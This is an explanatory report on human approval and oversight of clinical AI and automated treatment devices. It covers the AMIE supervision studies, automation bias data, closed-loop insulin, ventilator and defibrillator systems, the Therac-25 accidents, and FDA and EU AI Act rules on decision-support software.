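*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes alarm fatigue as common with drug alerts too. This fatigue could do more harm with draft orders. A doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it still follows her own plan, but if she approves a draft without reading it, the software's plan goes ahead, perhaps without anyone having thought about the patient.

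### Google's study of remote approval

Google's guardrailed AMIE, the version that could not give advice, had an approval step much like the one for draft orders. Vedadi and colleagues had it interview actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history by text chat, then wrote a note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor later reviewed the note on a screen that also showed the full conversation. The doctor could edit any part of the note, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

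For comparison, 20 doctors with little experience and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same cases under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors did not know who had done each interview. After the supervising doctors' review, independent doctors rated the overall quality as good in 68.3% of AMIE's cases, 43.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, and 35.0% of the doctors' cases. The comparison favours AMIE because the human groups had no training in this unfamiliar way of working.

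The supervisors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Their review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The independent doctors thought the supervisor had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

Even so, the supervisors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits tended to improve its follow-up plans. Some edits addressed matters that the ratings did not measure well, such as when a patient should seek urgent care. The supervisors had no training for the task, and told interviewers that they wanted easier ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care. They also found the reviews tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long. The study shows that supervision can save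 time, but gives little evidence that it improves a good AI's diagnoses.

In a clinical follow-up, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients under much closer supervision. They recruited 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment while a doctor watched live, ready to interrupt. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as still to come. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

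AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Independent doctors rated its treatment plans about as safe as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians never saw AMIE's plans, so the study did not test whether they would have approved a bad one. They did receive the conversation and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read either.

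Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's later *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the trial as ongoing.

### Whether a signature protects the patient

Critics of human approval argue that having a clinician sign without enough time or information only moves the blame to her. The hospital and the supplier can point to her name on the order, even if she had only ten seconds to read it. Defenders reply that even an imperfect reviewer catches some serious errors, and that an injured patient needs someone who must answer for the decision.

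The experiments give rough estimates of how often reviewers resist wrong advice.

| Reviewers | Right answers despite wrong AI advice |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% |
| Skin doctors who had been right alone | 64.6% |
| The same doctors, when a source seemed to support the AI | 34.8% |
| The same doctors, when no source seemed to | 92.0% |

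The figures for skin doctors overstate their performance because they leave out cases where the doctor did not know the answer. All the figures come from experiments where nobody could be hurt, and doctors may take more care with a real patient, or less at the end of a night shift. The figures support the defenders' claim that reviewers catch some errors. But if reviewers caught errors at the inexperienced radiologists' rate, approval would not have been worth a half-hour delay in the earlier worked example.

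Drug alerts also provide some evidence that imperfect review is useful. Pharmaceutical Press cites a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious. That is one potentially serious effect for about every 5,700 alerts, so the benefit is real but comes with many interruptions.

The critics are right that doctors can lack the time and information to check drafts properly. Checking 60 drafts at two minutes each would take a night doctor two hours. If she has only ten minutes, she has ten seconds for each draft. She would probably still notice a tenfold overdose but miss that the software had relied on an old blood result. Holding her solely responsible for that mistake would be unfair and would not make later shifts safer.

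Someone still has to be answerable, but not necessarily only the person who signed. The log can record how many drafts were waiting, how long the doctor had each one open and which data were on her screen. A hospital could then hold the doctor responsible for ignoring a clear warning, and the managers responsible for a workload that made proper checking impossible. On present evidence, hospitals should keep human approval for dangerous orders but should not treat a signature as proof that anyone checked.

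### Remedies for superficial review

Having doctors decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer, a common proposal, does not prevent overreliance. The skin doctors and the tumour-cell experts both did this and still abandoned right answers. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

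Having doctors enter their own plan before they review a draft order leaves a useful record. If a doctor planned 10 millimoles of potassium and then approved a draft for 40, the record system could prompt a pharmacist to check. Entering a separate plan takes time, so hospitals should probably reserve it for orders where a mistake could do irreversible harm.

A better-tested remedy is to show doctors which recommendations to question. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases, with errors in three of the AI's recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the true benefit could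 plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The traffic light may work less well in practice. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When errors arise naturally, several models can make the same one, and a green light on a shared mistake could make the doctor less careful. A hospital with an isolated system would also need enough hardware to run several models.

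Hospitals could also plant known errors among the real drafts. The trials used planted errors to measure doctors' attention, not to improve it, so the effect on later vigilance is uncertain, but the measurement itself would be valuable. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 46% and 74%. At one planted error per 100 drafts, a hospital would need 5,000 drafts for this estimate. The record system would have to block every planted order, even after a doctor signed it, and tell the doctor about the error at once. Starting with invented patients in a training copy of the record system would be safer.

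The evidence for limiting workload is indirect. In the tumour-cell experiment, more time did not reduce the number of harmful changes, but the errors were smaller. A hospital could limit how many drafts each doctor receives per hour and send the rest to another qualified doctor, if one is available. Otherwise the limit would only shift the delay to patients further down the queue.

Reducing the number of unnecessary drafts would help without extra staff. In the Boston study, seven out of eight dose-change alerts were inappropriate, and better rules could have removed many of them before any doctor saw them. The record system could also automatically reject drafts that break a dose cap or repeat an existing order, so the doctor can spend her time on mistakes that only someone who knows the patient would notice.

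## Devices that already treat without asking each time

Clinicians approve most treatments one at a time, but certain machines have long been exceptions. An implanted defibrillator can shock a patient's heart without anyone approving the shock, an insulin pump can change its dose every few minutes, and some ventilators adjust themselves from breath to breath. All three work under standing authorisation (level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale), within limits that a clinician sets.

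| | Implanted defibrillator | Automated insulin delivery | Closed-loop ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | The heart's electrical signals | Glucose under the skin | Blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, breathing effort |
| Decides | Whether a dangerous rhythm has lasted long enough to treat | How much insulin to give next | The size and rate of breaths, the pressure and the oxygen level |
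| Delivers | Rapid pacing or a shock | Small doses of insulin | Air and oxygen under pressure |
| Limits | The heart rate and duration that trigger treatment | A glucose target and a maximum dose | Target ranges for oxygen and carbon dioxide |

### The implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator picks up the heart's signals through a wire. Its main purpose is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. The patient passes out within seconds and usually dies within minutes without a shock, so no doctor could examine the rhythm and approve treatment in time.

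The device times each heartbeat. If the rate passes a threshold the cardiologist has programmed and stays above it for a programmed time, the device checks whether the signal looks like a less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers. If it does not, the device may either try a burst of rapid pacing, which can end some dangerous rhythms without a shock, or charge, deliver a shock and check the rhythm again.

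Most patients with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) go years without needing a shock. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed patients at one centre for a median of more than four years. One in eight had a first appropriate shock, meaning a shock for a dangerous rhythm that met the programmed criteria. Inappropriate shocks, which a device gives when it misreads a signal or reacts to a harmless rhythm, were about one-fifth as common.

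Some designs give inappropriate shocks more often. In the main trial of a newer defibrillator, whose wire lies outside the heart and veins, 9.8% of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year and 17.5% within three years, according to *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*. In about half of these episodes, the device wrongly counted signals from the heart's upper chambers as extra beats. The manufacturer changed the software, and *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports a first-year rate of 7.1% with the new version. Doctors' growing experience and patient selection may explain part of the improvement.

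Cardiologists can also reduce inappropriate shocks by changing the device's settings. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, which covers 14 years, 22% of patients had inappropriate shocks, some because their hearts beat fast during exercise. Doctors raised the heart rate that triggers treatment, eventually to between 230 and 250 beats a minute, and made the devices wait longer before treating. Inappropriate shocks fell quickly, and the devices still detected the life-threatening rhythms.

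Even an appropriate shock may be unnecessary, because some dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) describes expert recommendations to delay or avoid shocks for such rhythms. Shocks are painful and can cause lasting fear. Studies disagree on whether inappropriate shocks also shorten lives. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites older studies that linked them to a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in deaths, and a later analysis of five trials that found no such link.

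The implanted defibrillator is the hard case for any rule that irreversible actions need human approval. A shock can't be undone, but the patient would die waiting for approval, and that outweighs any harm a reviewer could prevent. Patients nearly always survive a needless shock but seldom survive when a needed one is missed. The patient also agreed to the implant beforehand, when there was time to discuss the risk. An irreversible action can therefore have standing authorisation, but the defibrillator is a precedent only for emergencies where delay is nearly always worse than mistaken treatment.

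### Automated insulin delivery

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose every few minutes. An algorithm predicts the glucose level, allowing for insulin the body has not yet used, and the pump gives slightly more or less insulin in response. Most systems are hybrids, in which the user still has to enter meals. A system that needs no meal entries received European approval for type 1 diabetes in January 2026, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*.

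Regulators first approved automated insulin delivery systems only for use outside hospital, where patients are less ill. The AIDING trial tested one on ordinary US hospital wards, in adults whose glucose was hard to control. ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports that patients using the automated system spent 67.7% of the time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. Patients who had several injections a day and wore the same sensor spent 40.8% of the time in that range, or about six and a half hours less per day. Low-glucose events were about equally common in both groups.

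The trial may make the device look somewhat better than it is. The study team chose the insulin settings for the automated group, while the hospitals' usual teams and diabetes specialists chose the doses for the others. Staff also checked the sensors twice a day, and an alarm sounded if glucose fell below 80 mg/dL or stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour.

Other hospital trials had similar results. In *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals*, Liarakos, Wilmot and colleagues pooled five trials with 300 patients outside intensive care. They found that automated insulin delivery increased the share of time patients' glucose stayed in the target range by 24.6 percentage points. It reduced high glucose without increasing low glucose. Few of the trials measured whether patients recovered faster or had fewer complications.

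Frequent glucose readings let the software give doses that would worry a person who checks only a few times a day. In *Perioperative Fully Closed-loop Versus Usual Care Glucose Management in Adults*, a trial in patients having major abdominal surgery, the median patient on the automated system received 34.3 units of insulin a day, compared with 3.5 under usual care. Time spent with low glucose did not differ significantly between the groups.

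Trials outside hospital give some idea of how rare serious harm is. *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults* (Ng, 2026) reports results for 188 people with type 1 diabetes. Average HbA1c started at 8.1% in both groups and fell over 13 weeks to 7.2% with automation and 8.0% with injections. None of the 125 people in the automated group had severe low blood sugar, but with a group that size the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. More people reported adverse events with automation (28 of 125) than with injections (3 of 63), though neither of the two serious events was related to the device. The device's manufacturer funded the trial.

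*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) had 319 participants. Kevin Liu reports in a JournalFeed summary that HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with automation and 0.3 without it. One person in the automated group had severe low blood sugar, which, according to HCPLive (2025), resolved with carbohydrate by mouth.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that a small trial in dialysis patients also had one severe episode during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time. Patients and staff who are used to automation need a plan for the hours when it stops.

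### Closed-loop ventilation

Ventilators push air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone. With INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop system, the clinician sets target ranges for oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the exhaled air. The ventilator then adjusts the size and rate of breaths, the pressure between breaths and the share of oxygen in the air it delivers.

The targets depend on the patient. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the main trial, lists the usual oxygen saturation range as 92% to 96%, and 95% to 99% for patients with brain injuries. In those patients, staff control the pressure between breaths by hand. Clinicians can override any setting. As the patient recovers, the ventilator gradually reduces its support, but it restores the previous level if breathing weakens or oxygen falls.

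The ACTiVE trial compared this system with conventional ventilation at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) analysed 1,201 patients. In the first 28 days, the automated group had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator, compared with 16.3 for the conventional group, a difference that could be due to chance. By day 28, 37.2% of the automated group and 36.5% of the conventional group had died.

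Automation kept patients closer to their targets, although only 13% of patients had enough data for that comparison. Severe lack of oxygen was less common with automation (16.0% against 21.1%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

The Bottom Line goes a little too far in concluding that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation, because the results are compatible with a death rate anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher. But the comparison group received unusually careful treatment from teams who followed a strict protocol, so the machine did well to roughly match them. In a hospital with fewer specialists, it might do better than the staff.

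Saving staff time may be the strongest reason to automate, but nobody measured it. In *Beyond equipoise*, Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), who include ACTiVE investigators, call this omission a missed opportunity. They point out that automation could also add work, because staff need training and have to supervise the machine.

### How engineers limit these devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers detailed guidance on limits for closed-loop devices, including ventilators, insulin systems and anaesthesia machines. The guidance is not legally binding, and the FDA warns that implants may need further precautions.

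The agency recommends fixed limits on how much the device can deliver at once and in total, and on how fast the dose can change. For example, a machine that controls anaesthetic gas and oxygen should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air. The device should also start automatic treatment only when it has enough information about the patient.

A device also needs a fallback mode for when it can no longer work safely. Suppose an anaesthesia machine adjusts a drug according to the patient's brain waves, and the sensor comes loose. The machine could continue at a preset rate, sound an alarm, and show the anaesthetist what went wrong and how much of the drug the patient has had. The fallback must give staff time to react and must not hinder them from taking over. Before automatic control resumes, the machine should prompt staff to enter any doses they gave by hand, or it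 could exceed the safe total.

An alarm on the patient's readings is not enough, because a closed-loop device can hide a decline. If a patient's lungs are failing, a ventilator may keep blood oxygen at 94% by raising the oxygen supply from 40% to 80%. No alarm sounds because the reading looks normal, whereas a nurse turning up the oxygen by hand would notice the decline. The FDA therefore wants devices to show how much treatment they are giving and to warn staff when they approach a limit. It also warns that clinicians who rarely make these adjustments may lose the skill to take over.

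The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the international standard for these controllers, IEC 60601-1-10. The current text, IEC (2020), covers many kinds of controller, including neural networks, but only if they use feedback measured from a patient. It cautions that ordinary software testing may not be enough to show that a controller is safe in every clinical condition. The commission planned a second edition for after 2024, but the 2020 amendment was still current in June 2026.

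### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows why limits should not depend on the software they are meant to limit. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that could block an unsafe beam whatever the software did. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the Therac-25's designers removed many of these interlocks and left safety almost entirely to software.

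An operator started each treatment on the Therac-25, so it was not a closed-loop device, but this human authorisation did not prevent the overdoses. Leveson and Turner report that the manufacturer's later corrections included a separate circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse.

Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A dose cap in a health record system is also software, so its value as a backup depends on how independent it is of the AI. If both calculate a child's dose from the same wrong weight, the cap will not catch the AI's mistake.

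### Conditions for standing authorisation

The devices all meet six conditions. Each has a narrow task, a measurable target and frequent feedback from the patient. Its doses stay within fixed bounds, it has a safe state to fall back on, and a clinician has set its limits for that patient.

Simply switching a device off is rarely safe. A patient could die within minutes if a ventilator stopped, so it has to keep delivering breaths while staff take over. The defibrillator only partly meets the requirement for a safe state, because doing nothing can be fatal when the heart's rhythm is abnormal. It can still act alone because its trigger is unusually clear and no person could respond in time.

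A language-model agent could meet most of the conditions if it handled a single type of order, but few if it managed a patient's whole care.

| Condition | Insulin system | Agent limited to potassium orders | Agent that manages a ward patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One drug | One drug | Any test, drug or referral |
| Measurable target | Glucose range | Potassium range | No single number |
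| Frequent feedback | Every few minutes | Usually a few blood tests a day at most | Minutes to weeks, depending on the action |
| Bounded doses | Limits in the device | Dose cap in the record system | Separate limits for every kind of action |
| Safe state | Preset dose or pause, then manual care | No new orders, running drips checked by a nurse | Different for each unfinished treatment |
| Limits set by a clinician | For each patient | For each patient or a defined group | Hard to foresee every case |

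### How far the comparison extends to language models

People who favour giving agents more authority can point out that a pump with a maximum rate will not exceed it, whether a simple formula or a neural network sends the command, and that a dose cap in the record system limits an agent in the same way. Language models can also use information that closed-loop devices do not. An insulin controller works from glucose readings, but a language model could read in the notes that the patient is about to fast before an operation.

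The main argument against giving an AI agent the same freedom is that it can make mistakes that a dose cap wouldn't prevent and that later readings or tests reveal too late. An insulin controller can only give too much or too little of one drug, and later glucose readings will usually show either mistake. If an agent orders potassium for a patient with failing kidneys and the next blood test is tomorrow morning, it will learn of the mistake too late to correct it.

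Agents are also much harder to test. The FDA suggests that manufacturers check a device across all combinations of its adjustable settings, and simulate lost sensors and unusual patients. Engineers can do this for a controller with a few numerical inputs, but nobody can test an agent on every possible set of clinical notes. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that small models could place different orders when given the same task twice. In its guidance, the FDA makes no specific recommendations for designing controllers that use machine learning, and tells manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

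The case against treating without asking each time is much stronger for an agent with a wide range of actions. The trials of insulin and ventilation devices show that machines can safely make many small adjustments towards a target a clinician has set, but they provide no evidence that a machine can safely choose the target or decide which of a hundred treatments a patient needs.

The comparison works better for a single narrow action, but a hospital may not need a language model for that. A short program can order a standard potassium dose when the blood result is in a set range and kidney function is normal, and it is far easier to test. A language model might be more useful as a check on that program. It could read the notes for reasons to withhold the dose, and be allowed to pause the order and call a doctor, but not to place an order or raise a dose. A mistaken pause would delay treatment,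 which is usually harmless when potassium is mildly low.

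## When the law lets software advise and when it requires more

In the United States, the law treats the short potassium program as a medical device because it orders treatment by itself. A company that wanted to sell it to hospitals would usually need the FDA's permission. Software that only advises doctors may not need permission.

Congress created this exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies it. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers.

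### The four criteria in US law

Advisory software falls outside the legal definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results or a clinical guideline.
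3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options to her.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation herself, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Nurses and pharmacists count as health professionals, but patients do not, so an app that recommends treatment directly to patients is a device. The health secretary can also bring a type of software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse effects on health.

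### One reading or a stream of readings

The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. A potassium result in the record and a single blood pressure reading are both medical information. Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device.

The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, and its examples show roughly what counts as a pattern. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart rates and oxygen levels is analysing a pattern, even if it takes the numbers from the health record. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours is also analysing a pattern. But software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood tests to suggest several options for intravenous fluids can stay outside device law.

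Nurses' ordinary observations, taken every few hours, fall between these examples. The FDA says that routine vital signs from separate encounters generally do not form a pattern "by themselves", but there is some doubt about whether software that analyses a whole night of them meets the first criterion. The bedside monitor that followed the surgical patient clearly fails it, because its software analyses a continuous stream of heart rates.

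### Recommendations and directives

Under the third criterion, software may give a doctor a list of treatments and may rank them, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided it meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison with the 2022 version, lists this relaxation as one of three main changes.

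For example, software may recommend one particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis, similar to the conclusions Bonn's system drafts. If the same software analysed the scan itself, it would be a device that the FDA intends to regulate.

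This allowance is weaker than an exemption because the software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy without Congress. A hospital that buys such a product should ask whether it meets all four criteria or depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce its device requirements.

The guidance does not list draft orders as a separate category. A draft that a doctor must review and can change looks similar to the treatment plans the FDA allows. But the draft order for the patient with a potassium of 2.9 needed a prompt decision, so software that drafts such orders would probably fail the fourth criterion.

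### Why urgent software fails

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the data it needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data in the patient's case.

Software can fail this test even when the decision is not urgent. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but doctors cannot see which information it used, how the test cases differed from the training cases, or what most influenced the recommendation, so the program is a device. Publishing a model's weights would not make it easier to pass, because a doctor cannot tell from them whether the test patients resembled hers.

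Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the legal test for software that only advises, however well the maker explains it. The FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to miss what it does not flag. The agency argues that this tendency grows in an emergency because the user has too little time to consider other information.

### One tool in four versions

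Suppose a company sells a tool that warns of heart problems in hospital patients, and offers it in four versions.

| Version | Main reason for the result | Result under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of a heart attack over the coming years, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test in the record | Doctors have time to check the basis | Device rules not enforced, if the tool meets the other criteria |
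| Estimates the risk in the next 24 hours, from the same data | The decision is time-critical | Regulated device |
| Analyses the live heart trace for dangerous rhythms | The trace is a pattern, and the output is a specific diagnosis | Regulated device |
| Detects a dangerous rhythm and starts treatment by itself | The software replaces the professional's decision | Regulated device |

The first two versions closely follow an example in the guidance. They use the same data and might use the same model, so they differ only in the period the prediction covers. The third would be a device even if the doctor had a week to consider the result, because it analyses a signal. The guidance gives no example of automatic treatment like the fourth version's, but the exception covers only support for a professional's decisions, so this version cannot qualify. The FDA's separate guidance on closed-loop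 devices is more relevant to it.

A sepsis alarm is a medical device even if it uses only ordinary medical information from the patient's record. The FDA's clearance of TREWS, which only displays a warning, is consistent with this. Software can therefore fall under device law even if it only advises.

Isolating the software doesn't change these answers, because the four criteria concern its data, output and user, not its network connection. If the hospital moved the 24-hour version from a cloud service to an on-site server, patient data would be less exposed, but the doctor would have no more time to check the prediction.

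The guidance is not binding, and a company may show in another way that its software meets the criteria. But the criteria are part of a statute, so a company that ignores the guidance takes a legal risk. The guidance helps determine which products need FDA oversight. It does not regulate medical practice, and other laws govern who may prescribe and whether a doctor was negligent.

### The dispute over "time-critical"

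The term "time-critical" comes from the FDA's interpretation of the four statutory criteria, not from the criteria themselves. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions of this kind without a clear basis in the statute and had held back useful software.

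In 2022 the FDA excluded urgent software mainly under the third criterion. It still excludes such software, but now mainly under the fourth. The correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, although several examples still cite both criteria. Relying on the fourth criterion strengthens the legal argument, because the statute requires that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, which takes time.

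A second criticism is that the guidance sets no limit, in minutes, hours or days, for what counts as time-critical. In its examples, a prediction for the next 24 hours is time-critical, while an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is not. The examples do not settle how the FDA would treat a prediction for the next seven days.

Some of the FDA's examples are also hard to reconcile. The agency treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, but doesn't say how far ahead the software predicts. It does not treat drug-allergy warnings as time-critical, though a doctor may see one seconds before signing an order. It is sensible to treat the warnings differently because they match two known facts and are easy to check. But then the real test is how easily a doctor can check the output, and the number of hours is only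 a rough guide to that.

A vague product description matters because the company's description helps determine how the law treats the product. A company might say its score measures "general risk" and not mention the next 24 hours, but nurses could still use the score to decide whom to see first that night. A hospital should therefore consider how its wards will use a score as well as how it is labelled.

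The evidence for the FDA's reason is mixed. The only source the FDA cites on automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The tumour-cell experiment supports it only in part, and doctors in other trials followed wrong advice even when they had several minutes per case. Doctors can therefore rely too much on software even when a decision is not urgent, so being able to check non-urgent software does not by itself make it safe.

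The FDA's rule is reasonable for urgent software. It allows companies to sell the software but requires that somebody test it first, because a doctor at the bedside cannot be expected to catch its errors. The agency could keep that principle and publish more examples for predictions of events one day to three months ahead.

### Device law in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Software that analyses data about an individual patient for a medical purpose is generally a device, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. All four versions of the heart tool would therefore probably be devices in Europe.

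Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class for most medical software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Whether harm can be undone therefore matters under European law when a manufacturer classifies the product, not each time a doctor signs an order.

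Before a device in class IIa or above goes on sale, its maker must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, AI is "high-risk" under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Most AI medical devices need one, but some class I devices do not because their makers can certify them themselves.

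Makers of high-risk devices must satisfy both laws, but they do not need two separate approvals. One notified body can carry out both assessments together, according to MDCG (2025), a set of answers from the EU's device coordination group. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from the notified bodies' association, confirms this and warns that the bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act. Devices could be delayed if the bodies are slow to get that designation.

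### What makers and hospitals must do under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
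- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The measures must suit the system's risks and its degree of autonomy. A maker can build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. For the potassium agent, a safe stop would have to cover drips already running.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties that the article places on deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and representative enough. It must also tell staff and their representatives before it introduces the system.

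The hospital must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities. An isolated hospital would have to do all this itself, at any hour, because the maker could not switch off the server from outside.

The word "support" in Article 26 could prove important. The night doctor with ten minutes for 60 drafts may be competent, trained and authorised, but she hardly has the support she needs. The article does not set a maximum workload, so courts or regulators would have to decide whether her hospital had broken the law.

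The AI Act requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but Article 26, which covers hospitals' duties, does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this division of responsibility in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The omission is a weakness because the hospital controls staffing, workload and the time available for each decision. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, since flawed advice appears to have misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

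### What the AI Act does not require

Neither article requires a person to approve every treatment. Under Article 14, a closed-loop insulin system can change the dose every few minutes, provided that people can understand, override and stop it. The text therefore allows both standing and case-by-case authorisation.

The same article does require human approval before action in another case. If a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for example from a face on camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. EU lawmakers set no such requirement for treatment.

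Other laws may still require human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, but for health data they require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Software that decided by itself to refuse a patient surgery would probably come under this rule. It is much less clear whether each small change to an insulin dose would count as a separate decision. National law on medical practice may add further limits.

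Under Article 25, a hospital is also treated as an AI system's provider, and takes on the maker's duties, if it changes the system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Bonn's compliance department classed the hospital as a deployer of a text assistant. If the hospital turned that assistant into a tool that drafted treatment orders, it would have to reassess whether it was still a deployer or had become the provider.

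### Which dates apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main start date for medical devices is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
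| Type and model already on the market before its date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A triage tool can be both a medical device and a listed use, so a hospital planning to use one would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Whether the 2030 deadline covers a public hospital may depend on how national law classifies the hospital.

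The rule for older systems applies to the type and model, not to each individual copy. If a company sells the first copy of an infection detector in June 2028, it can keep selling identical copies after August without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The rule spares hospitals from replacing working equipment, but it also gives companies a reason to leave old models unchanged. In isolated hospitals, where updates are already slow, that could keep outdated models in use for longer. The older device rules on safety and monitoring after sale would still apply.

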